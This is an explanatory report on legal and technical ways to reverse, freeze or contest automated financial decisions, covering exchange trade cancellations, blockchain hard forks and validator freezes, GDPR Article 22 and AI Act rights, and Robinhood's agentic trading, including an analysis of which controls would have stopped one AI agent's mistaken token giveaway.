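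Elliott had few legal routes to compensation. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that British exchanges are immune from damages claims over their work as regulators, except under human rights law. Elliott therefore argued that the LME had interfered with its property. The Court of Appeal, unlike the High Court, accepted that the trades were property. But Elliott had always held them subject to the LME's power to cancel, so the cancellation did not infringe its rights, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*.

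#### What procedure the exchange had to follow

Because the LME acts partly as a public regulator, traders can ask a court to review its decisions, which they could not do with an ordinary company. The court checks that the exchange stayed within its powers, used them for a proper purpose, gathered enough information and reached a rational decision by a fair process. It does not ask whether a judge would have made the same choice.

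Elliott argued that the LME should have consulted traders before cancelling, but the courts held that fairness did not require it. The decision was urgent, and the traders' views would have been easy to predict because each stood to gain or lose. Still, Elliott could have a court examine the decision in public, which an American trader would struggle to do against an exchange with absolute immunity.

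The FCA later examined how the LME had let the price rise so fast. FOW (2025) reported that only fairly junior operations staff were on duty in the early hours, and that they did not tell senior managers about the surge. They also switched off the price bands that were meant to slow such moves. In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. It was the regulator's first such action against a British exchange.

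The fine of roughly $12 million went to public funds, so it did not compensate the traders whose profits the LME had cancelled. It was also less than 3 per cent of what Elliott had claimed. An exchange that can cancel trades so cheaply has less reason to keep the controls that act earlier working.

### Reversal or finality

The simplest argument for reversing a trade is that nobody meant to make it at that price. Pulsar would never have paid 250 times the going rate, and a seller who receives one cent for a $40 share has not made a considered investment decision. In the Federal Register, Nasdaq argued for fewer cancellations but still thought the market needed some way to undo trades that slip through at clearly erroneous prices.

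Cancelling a trade can also protect people who had no part in it. If one member of a clearing house defaults, the others may have to cover the loss, and they may sell their own holdings to raise the money. Mining Weekly reported that the judges in the nickel case considered the cancellation vital for the stability of the wider market.

The argument for finality is that the other party to a trade may have already made further trades that depend on it. Suppose a dealer sells 100 tonnes of nickel on the LME at $80,000 a tonne and buys the same amount elsewhere at $78,000, locking in a $200,000 profit. The LME then cancels the sale, and the price falls back to $48,000. The dealer still owns the nickel bought elsewhere and has lost $3 million on a position that had carried almost no risk.

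Dealers who expect an exchange to cancel their trades will trade less when prices are extreme, or demand a better price for the risk. After the High Court ruling, Elliott complained of "an absence of trade certainty prior to settlement", and Jane Street argued that exchanges should respect trades made in good faith (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). The two firms had money at stake, but their point also applies to small traders who cannot afford to sue.

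Easy cancellation would also rescue careless traders at the expense of careful ones. An old Nasdaq guide warned firms that saying they had made a mistake might not be enough to cancel a trade. A generous deadline for claiming an error would also let a trader watch the market, keep the trade if it became profitable and call it an error if it did not. In the late 1990s, Nasdaq shortened the deadline for trades made before the market opened, partly because it feared such abuse, according to FINRA.

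The same concern applies to trades an AI agent makes by mistake. If exchanges cancelled these trades freely, brokers and developers would have less reason to pay for order limits and testing, and the agent's counterparties would bear some of the cost.

The case for reversal is strongest when the price is far beyond a threshold known in advance and the exchange acts within minutes. Reversal under these conditions corrects the worst errors and lets other traders judge which of their trades are safe. Preventing defaults is a weaker justification when the exchange's own failures helped cause the danger, as at the LME, although by 08:15 on 8 March the alternatives may have been worse. An exchange in that position could reasonably be required to compensate traders for hedges left open by the cancellations.

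Some venues let trades stand even at extreme prices. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken did so after bitcoin fell to C$24,250 in its Canadian dollar market, around 70 per cent below the price elsewhere. Smith (2026), in *Kraken to Honor BTC/CAD Trades After 70% Price Dislocation*, attributes the plunge to a shortage of orders, which also set off the trades on Quoine. An American stock exchange that reviewed an evening fall of that size would normally have cancelled the trades.

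Changing the price can be a better compromise than cancelling the trade. If an exchange cut the price of the dealer's nickel sale from $80,000 to $60,000, the dealer would lose $1.8 million instead of $3 million and would not be left with unsold nickel. The two sides can also agree on a change themselves. Cboe, which runs several American options exchanges, has offered an online tool for this since 28 September 2026 (Nikolova, 2026, *Cboe to launch self-service Mutual Adjust/Bust tool in Customer Web Portal*). But a buyer who bought cheaply from someone's malfunctioning agent has little reason to agree.

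## Freezing and reversing transactions on blockchains since 2016

Quoine could reverse B2C2's trades because it recorded them in its own accounts. If B2C2 had already withdrawn the bitcoin to its own wallet, Quoine could not have taken it back. A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers, and usually no company can correct it.

### Why a confirmed transfer is final

Suppose Anna sends ten ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to Ben. Her wallet software signs the transfer with her private key, a secret number that proves she controls the coins. Computers called validators (or miners, on some systems) check the signature and add the transfer to the ledger. From then on, only Ben's key can move the ten ether. If Anna mistyped the address, she can ask whoever controls it to send the coins back. A validator cannot return them for her, because the other computers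 reject any transfer without the holder's signature.

A smart contract is a program that runs on the ledger, holds its own coins and pays them out under fixed conditions. By default nobody, including its author, can edit it or switch it off, so any bugs are permanent. There are five main exceptions.

| Power | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pause function | People the contract names, often its developers | Stops some or all of one contract's functions |
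| Administrator key | Developers, or token holders who vote | Changes the contract's code or settings, and sometimes moves its coins |
| Time delay | Nobody; it runs automatically | Holds a withdrawal or a code change for a set period |
| Issuer freeze | The company behind a stablecoin, a token it promises to redeem for ordinary money | Stops an address from moving that company's coins |
| Collective action | Validators acting together | Ignores an address, halts the blockchain or changes balances |

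Developers must write pauses, keys and delays into a contract in advance, and they often limit them deliberately. Balancer, an exchange built from smart contracts, set its power to pause each pool of coins to expire some time after launch, so that users would not have to trust its team forever. When a thief took more than $100 million in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools but could no longer pause many of the older ones.

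Required waiting periods can also delay urgent fixes. In September 2021 a faulty update caused the lending service Compound to hand out too many reward tokens, putting about $80 million at risk. Any change to the code had to go through a seven-day process of voting and waiting, which gives users time to withdraw if they distrust a change. As a result, nobody could fix the bug for a week.

Stablecoin issuers can act faster. Circle and Tether, the two largest, can block an address, and Tether can also destroy the blocked coins and issue new ones to the victim. But Tether's freezes needed two approvals, and the first appeared on the public ledger before the second was given, which warned the thief. The compliance firm AMLBot estimated in 2025 that people had moved about $78 million out between the two approvals.

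### The DAO, 2016

The DAO ("decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016 investors put in about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million. On 17 June an attacker began to drain it. Members could leave the fund by moving their share to a separate "child" contract, but the code paid out the share before it reduced the member's balance. The attacker's program requested another payment each time it received one, and the fund paid again because its records still showed the full balance. About 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the total, ended up in the attacker's child contract.

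The stolen ether stayed in the child contract for at least 27 days, as the SEC noted in its 2017 report on the DAO. Every child contract opened with a waiting period, and after that any withdrawal needed a proposal and at least a week of debate. The designers had meant these delays for running a fund, but they also gave everyone else a month to organise. Volunteers used the flaw the attacker had exploited to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

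Ethereum's developers first proposed a freeze, in which miners would ignore any transaction that took ether from the DAO or its child DAOs. Researchers then found that the freeze would let anyone flood the network for free, because a miner often has to run a transaction's program to discover whether it touches the DAO, and earns no fee if it then rejects the transaction. The developers therefore dropped the plan.

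Ethereum's developers wrote new software that made a one-off change to the ledger. On 20 July 2016, the computers running it moved about 12 million ether from the DAO and its child DAOs to a refund contract, where investors could collect one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. Other payments made since June were unaffected. Developers call such a change a hard fork because computers that keep the old software reject it and continue with a separate ledger.

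The objectors kept the original chain running, and it survives as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the stolen ether. They pointed out that the DAO's terms gave its code priority over any description of it in words, so on a literal reading the attacker had only used the contract as written. They also feared that once people had changed the ledger for a good cause, governments and other powerful groups would demand changes for worse ones. In an online vote weighted by holdings, about 87 per cent had supported the fork, but the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether.

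The argument about the code seems weak, because investors had not agreed to let a stranger empty the fund. The objectors made a stronger argument when they said that rescue would depend on who had lost money. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so much of the community had a stake in the refund. In November 2017 a stranger took control of an unclaimed contract and triggered its self-destruct function. Hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity relied on that contract, and about 514,000 ether was locked up as a result. Parity's developers proposed a change to release it, but a majority in another weighted vote opposed the change, and the ether is still locked.

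### Sui's validators freeze a thief's coins, 2025

On 22 May 2025 a thief exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and took coins worth about $220 million. Within hours, Sui's validators put the thief's two addresses on a list of senders to ignore. Sui confirms a transaction only when validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power sign it, so those with just over a third can block one by refusing. The validators' refusal trapped about $160 million. The thief had already moved the other $60 million or so to Ethereum, where Sui's validators have no power.

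Ethereum's developers had abandoned much the same freeze, but it was practical on Sui because a transaction there specifies the coins it will use and includes their owner's signature. A validator can therefore spot a listed address without running the whole program.

Because the freeze did not return the coins to the victims, the validators voted on a software change that would let a designated account move them without the thief's key. Validators with about 91 per cent of the voting power approved it within a week. The coins went to an account controlled jointly by Cetus, the security firm OtterSec and the Sui Foundation, which supports the network. A loan from the foundation helped to cover the rest of the losses.

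Ethereum had taken 33 days to act and ended up with two ledgers. Sui acted faster and did not split, partly because only a little over a hundred validators had to coordinate. Critics replied that a group this small could freeze anyone's funds. Other blockchains also have this power. In 2025, researchers at the exchange Bybit examined 166 blockchains and found built-in ways to freeze funds in 16.

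Nobody seriously disputed that the Cetus coins were stolen. A case like Quoine's would be much harder for validators, because they would have to decide whether a trader who sold at 250 times the going rate had acted in good faith. The five judges in Quoine's case were divided on that question, and validators have no procedure for hearing the trader's side.

### What administrator keys put at risk

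A court can order whoever holds a blockchain service's administrator key to use it. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered Oasis, a service for managing cryptocurrency contracts, to retrieve assets linked to a large theft the year before. Oasis used its key and recovered about $225 million. It said this was possible only because of a previously unknown weakness in the design of the key's powers, so its ordinary customers had been trusting the key-holders with more power than they realised.

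Tornado Cash mixes people's coins together to hide where they came from, and its developers had given up the power to change its main contracts. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, and Circle promptly froze the coins it had issued that were held at the listed addresses. More than two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Treasury had no authority to sanction the unchangeable contracts as property, because nobody could own or control them. Circle could therefore cut people off from their coins long before a court had examined the government's legal argument. The lack of control over a contract also carries a risk, since anyone who loses coins to a fault in an unchangeable contract can sue for their return only if they can find the person who took them.

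Thieves also target the keys used to approve changes. The lending service Radiant Capital required three of eleven key-holders to approve a change. In October 2024, attackers infected three developers' computers with malware that displayed routine transactions while the developers' signing devices approved ones that gave the attackers control of the lending contracts. The attackers stole about $50 million. Requiring more signatures would have made the theft harder, but it also slows down an emergency stop.

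What a key can do probably matters more. Someone who steals a key that can only pause a contract can trap people's money for a while but cannot take it. A few people could therefore safely hold a pause key and use it immediately, while code changes and coin transfers waited several days in public view. At Compound, a power to pause the rewards would have stopped the losses during the week of voting on the fix. The pause should expire unless a wider group renews it, so that the key-holders cannot trap the money indefinitely.

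### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Article 36 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to have a stop mechanism. It binds those who sell applications using such contracts and those who deploy the contracts for others. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* lists the main duties: robust access controls, an archive of transactions and code, a safe way to terminate or interrupt the contract, and consistency with the agreement it carries out. Article 36 does not require a way to reverse what the contract has already done, and it does not cover most payments or trades in shares or tokens.

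In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, set out to simplify the EU's digital laws, partly by deleting Article 36. The Commission said that terms such as "robustness" were not clearly defined and that no harmonised standards existed. It also argued that a stop mechanism might be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can alter. Developers also worried that the article might apply to ordinary software that only automates access to data.

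The complaint about vague terms is fair. The argument about compatibility is weaker, because stablecoins with freeze functions in their code have worked on public blockchains for years. A permanent ledger preserves past transactions, but it does not prevent a contract from rejecting new ones. The article does rule out contracts that nobody controls, and many blockchain developers regard that lack of control as the whole point.

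Article 36 was still in force in early December 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a separate law that took effect in July, amended the AI Act and an aviation regulation but not the Data Act. The wider omnibus remains a proposal. In June the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft text for the member states, kept the proposed deletion. The same month, the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) opposed it, warning of "a regulatory gap in automated data-sharing systems", but accepted that the legal uncertainty needed attention.

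The member states settled their position on 21 October, but talks cannot start until the Parliament has agreed its own, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A split in the Parliament's largest political group has since paused work there, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus*.

### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

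Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with a social media account and a wallet on the Solana blockchain. The developer Nik Pash built it, gave it $50,000 and access to trading tools, and told it that it could amuse itself. Pash describes what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online. Then its session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new one. Before the software shortens a long conversation, it normally prompts the agent to save important facts, but the crash skipped that step. The agent reread its old messages and resumed the purchases and gifts, but it did not find out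 that it already owned millions of tokens.

On 22 February 2026, someone asked an AI agent for 4 SOL, Solana's currency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of a token and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the new purchase and sent them all.

Pash valued the gift at roughly $450,000, and SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings* valued it at slightly less. ForkLog and DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* put it at about $250,000. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens.

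The OECD incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), attributes the transfer to a misread request. According to Pash, the agent understood the request but misjudged its own balance. An instruction never to give away more than $500 would therefore probably have failed, because the agent mistook the tokens for a $300 purchase. The check had to be in the wallet software, where it could measure the amount actually being sent.

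A cap of $1,000 per transfer, enforced there, would have blocked the gift at any of the estimated values and still allowed the usual tips, but the software would have needed a price for the token. A cap on SOL alone would not have stopped the mistake, because the agent spent only about $300 worth of SOL. A ban on sending more than a tenth of any holding would also have worked, without needing a price, because a normal tip was roughly 0.1 per cent of the agent's tokens and this one was all of them. Limiting the money in the wallet did not work, because strangers could add to it without asking Pash.

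Pash could also have required his own approval for large transfers. Such requests would have been rare enough that he would not have clicked through them out of habit, as happened with Citi's warnings. But each request would have needed to show the transfer's dollar value or its share of the wallet, since "52 million tokens" looks unremarkable for a coin worth less than a cent.

It is less certain that a delay would have helped. The recipient sold the tokens so quickly that the delay would have had to come before the transfer, and somebody would have had to notice the pending transfer in time. Earlier that day, the agent had been stuck for more than six hours before Pash checked on it. A one-day wait on large transfers to new addresses, with an alert to Pash's phone, would probably have been enough, but the same wait on every transaction would have made the agent useless for trading.

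Pash had little chance of reversing the transfer. Services that launch such tokens usually give up the power to freeze them, to reassure buyers, and validators are very unlikely to change a ledger over a gift that the owner's agent signed. But the mistake made the token famous, the agent earned a fee whenever people traded it, and by the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000.

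## The legal right to contest an automated decision since 2018

Pash owned the agent that gave away its tokens, so he had nobody to complain to. When a bank or broker runs the software, people affected by its decisions may have a legal right to challenge them. In the European Union, this right comes mainly from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

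### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The regulation's examples are automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement.

A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain similar safeguards.

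Suppose a broker's software freezes a customer's account as suspicious, and no employee looks at the case. The customer cannot sell shares while the market falls, which is probably a serious enough effect for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The broker might argue that it needs automatic freezes to perform its contract. The customer could then ask for an employee to review the case, explain that the suspicious deposit came from selling a house, and ask the broker to lift the freeze. But the GDPR gives the broker a month to respond, or up to three months if the request is complex, and the shares may have lost much of their value by then.

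Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR bans automated decisions or only lets people object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) pointed out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the answer has far-reaching consequences for both companies and the people affected. If Article 22 gave only a right to object, a company could make these decisions automatically until someone objected.

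### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), settled that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The case was its first opportunity to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

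A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

That argument would have left OQ unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain SCHUFA's calculation. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU therefore held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a determining role in the bank's decision on the loan.

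AI agents often divide work between companies in the same way. If one company's model rates customers and a broker's software nearly always acts on the rating, the first company cannot escape Article 22 by calling the rating advice. The judgment does not settle how often an employee must depart from a model's recommendation for the decision to no longer be "solely" automated.

OQ complained to the data protection regulator in October 2018 and waited more than five years for this ruling. The German court then still had to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

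### Dun & Bradstreet: what a company has to explain

The next dispute was over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused it to a customer, CK, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk. Yet the score the agency sent her showed that her credit was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

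An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not given a proper explanation, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the agency had done enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert said CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

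The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognises "a genuine right to an explanation", whose main purpose is to let people contest automated decisions. However complex the system, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person affected can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either.

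The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed with different personal data. CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. That would help her with her next application, which Huang and Grote would call recourse, but it would not show her that the agency had the wrong address. To find that error, she would need a copy of her data, which the GDPR lets her request separately.

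Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

If an agent built on a language model made the decision, the explanation should come from the agent's log, because the model's later account of its reasons may be wrong.

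### The British and American versions

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The United States has no general equivalent, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, 2025 Act | US, Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Serious decisions made solely by automated means | Serious decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | Refusals of credit, by a person or a program |
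| May a company automate them? | Only under one of three exceptions | Generally yes, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records | Yes |
| Reasons | An explanation on request | Information about the decision | The specific main reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them |
| Human review | Yes | Yes | No |

The British change mainly loosens the conditions for automating a decision. A lender, for example, no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract or that the customer consented, provided it uses no sensitive data. The customer can still state their view, get a human to intervene and contest the result afterwards. The European Commission has proposed a smaller change in the Digital Omnibus, which would let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

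An American lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons, such as a short credit history, and not just say that the applicant's score was too low. If the reason comes from an error in a credit file, another law lets the applicant dispute the entry, and the credit agency usually has 30 days to investigate. The European rule lets applicants contest the decision with a person, but an American lender does not have to have a person reconsider the application.

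### Stop buttons and explanations in the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Three of its articles concern intervention and contestability for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to ignore or reverse its output and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (quoted in Perez) that leaves it in a safe state. A credit-scoring system is easy enough to stop safely, since applications can wait in a queue. But a trading system might stop with half a hedge in place, and the Act does not define what would count as safe then. Perez found binding stopping requirements in only seven of forty instruments, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart.

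Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. The people affected cannot order a suspension, but they can complain to the regulator.

Article 86 lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when an employee made the decision using the system's output. It does not entitle the person to a new decision or a human reviewer.

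#### What the 2026 delay changed

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market by the new date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

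Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not delay. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the date for everything not listed separately, so the right formally applies already. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes the Annex III systems high-risk was delayed. A lender could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

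The exemption for older systems could extend the wait, because its wording covers the whole AI Act. A lender that keeps using an unchanged credit model from 2026 might never have to comply with Article 86. Its customers would still have the GDPR right to an explanation, but only if the model effectively made the decision.

### Does the AI Act cover trading agents?

An AI agent that only trades is not high-risk under the AI Act, though some vendors tell customers that trading agents are. The only financial uses listed in Annex III, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, are assessing people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

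The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirms that the list is exhaustive. The draft explains that credit scoring is listed because a score can cut people off from essential services such as housing, electricity and ordinary loans, and it expressly excludes buying securities and margin trading (trading with money borrowed from the broker) from those services. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, and only the CJEU can give a final interpretation. But national regulators will probably follow them, and the text of Annex III supports the same reading.

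A trading agent could become high-risk if it also performed another task, such as a credit check. Suppose a bank's agent reads a customer's statements, judges whether the customer can repay a personal loan, and then invests the money. The European Commission would assess the linked steps as one system, so the credit check would make the whole agent high-risk. The bank could not avoid this by splitting the agent into modules or simply by having an employee approve each loan.

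The high-risk category in the draft is narrow enough to exclude a model that decides only whether a broker should lend customers money against their shares. The American duty to give reasons has no such exception, so a customer refused a margin loan in New York may get more of an explanation under credit law than one in Paris gets under the AI Act.

The draft also leaves out systems that handle complaints about loan decisions without reassessing the customer's credit. A lender could therefore use a lightly regulated chatbot to answer people who challenge a high-risk system's decisions. If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the lender must still provide a human when the customer asks for one.

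#### Who is left without a right

The table applies the two EU laws to typical disputes.

| Person affected | Right to contest under GDPR Article 22 | Right to an explanation under AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone whom software refuses a personal loan | Yes | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| A customer whose account software freezes | Probably | No |
| A customer whose broker's agent sells too many shares | Arguable | No |
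| A customer whose own agent sells too many shares | Usually not | No |
| The trader on the other side of an agent's order | No | No |
| An investor who loses money because of a trading halt | No | No |

The third case, a mistaken sale by a broker's agent, is the least certain. The wording of Article 22 seems to fit, because the sale changes what the customer owns and no human made the decision. But the GDPR describes these decisions as evaluating something personal, such as a customer's reliability or finances, and a broker could argue that its agent merely misread an order. Even if a challenge succeeded, the exchange would not have to cancel the trade, so the customer would need compensation from the broker.

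The trader on the other side of an agent's trade has a weaker claim, because the agent chose a price and quantity without deciding anything about that trader, whose name it probably never received. If the trader is a company, as B2C2 was, the GDPR gives it no rights. A trading halt uses no personal data and applies to everyone who holds the share. The same is true of Robinhood's 2021 ban on buying certain stocks.

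Not all of these gaps should be filled with a right to human review. Someone who bought shares from an agent at a fair price has nothing to contest, and letting either side reopen the deal would undermine the finality of trades. An investor hurt by a wrongful trading halt has a better case, but needs a review of the exchange's decision and perhaps compensation, and privacy law is poorly suited to providing either.

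### Designing a decision so that people can contest it

A legal right to contest a decision is of little use if the company's system has no way to reopen it. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that this right should shape the system's design from the start, and that it means more than human intervention or registering an objection. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, draw on earlier research to list features that a contestable system needs, including explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system.

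In practice the person needs notice, reasons, time to object, a reviewer who can change the result, and a remedy. Suppose a customer has borrowed from a broker to buy €20,000 of shares. The shares fall, and the broker's software finds the account €2,000 short of the required collateral. A contestable system could work as follows:

1. It sends an alert to the customer's phone before selling anything.
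2. The alert gives the shortfall and the share price used to calculate it.
3. The customer has two hours to pay or object.
4. If the customer objects, an employee checks whether the price was right and whether a payment is on its way, and can postpone the sale.
5. If the software sells because of a wrong price, the broker buys the shares back or pays the difference.

If the shares fall another 5 per cent during the two hours, the account loses a further €1,000, and the broker may have to bear that loss if the customer cannot pay. When the shortfall is large and the market is falling, it may be better to sell at once and review the sale afterwards. The remedy then matters more, because an objection can no longer prevent the sale.

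From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used its MiDAS software to accuse thousands of claimants of fraud, often without proper notice. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. The agency sent many of its questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work, and gave them ten days to reply. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong.

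### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Few people who could challenge a decision do so. Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. Doctors often need the insurer's approval before treating a patient. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, analysed the insurers' own reports of requests for approval in 2023. The insurers refused about 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those they reconsidered.

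That comes to roughly 306,000 reversals, or fewer than one in ten refusals. About four-fifths of appeals succeeded, but the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends missing documents. Still, if a fifth of the 2.8 million unchallenged refusals would have been reversed on appeal, that would be about 565,000 more reversals, nearly twice as many as the appeals produced.

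KFF's figures mix decisions by people with decisions by software, and a refused operation is more urgent than a poor trade. Someone who loses €40 to an agent's mistake is even less likely to spend an evening on an appeal than someone refused an operation. Companies should therefore look for similar errors whenever an appeal succeeds, as Michigan did much too late, and correct them for customers who never complained.

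### Is the human review real?

Critics object that the human reviewer often just approves what the software produces. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a program that flagged them in batches. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to consider a patient's circumstances. Cigna replied that the program did a simple check on routine claims and sped up payments to doctors.

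*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. They tend to miss the algorithm's errors and sometimes override it when it is right. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because a reviewer's presence makes a bad system look acceptable and gives its owner someone else to blame. Green would instead require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

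Other research is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made a risk-scoring tool display some wrong scores. Staff followed the tool less often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and other records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants did not generally follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert.

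Whether a review counts as human intervention seems to depend on what the reviewer knows and is allowed to do. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, states that a reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision and consider all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. Cigna's doctors had the authority to change decisions but did not take the time to use it.

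A reviewer who hears an appeal has an advantage over one who approves decisions in bulk, because the person affected has pointed out what might be wrong. The Medicare figures support this, since the insurers' own reviewers reversed most of the refusals that reached them. A company could test its reviewers by adding decisions it knows to be wrong to their queue and counting how many they catch. Regulators could ask for that figure and the average time spent on each case, which would have exposed a 1.2-second review.

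## AI agents trading in retail brokerage accounts

Privacy law rarely helps a customer whose own agent makes a bad trade, so the customer depends on the broker's controls and contract. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood launched Agentic Trading, which lets American customers connect AI agents to a brokerage account. It shows how these controls work for people with a few hundred or a few thousand dollars to invest.

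### How an outside agent connects

Customers connect an AI agent to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer adds a Robinhood link to an AI app such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, logs in to Robinhood on a desktop computer, and opens a separate "agentic account". The agent can trade only in that account.

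Suppose the customer types "Buy $200 of Ford". Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools the model can use, including tools for checking a price and for simulating, placing or cancelling an order. The model produces a request to use a tool, the AI app sends it to Robinhood, and Robinhood's conventional software carries it out. Robinhood then notifies the customer of the trade by phone notification. The customer can disconnect the agent with one tap, according to Robinhood (2026).

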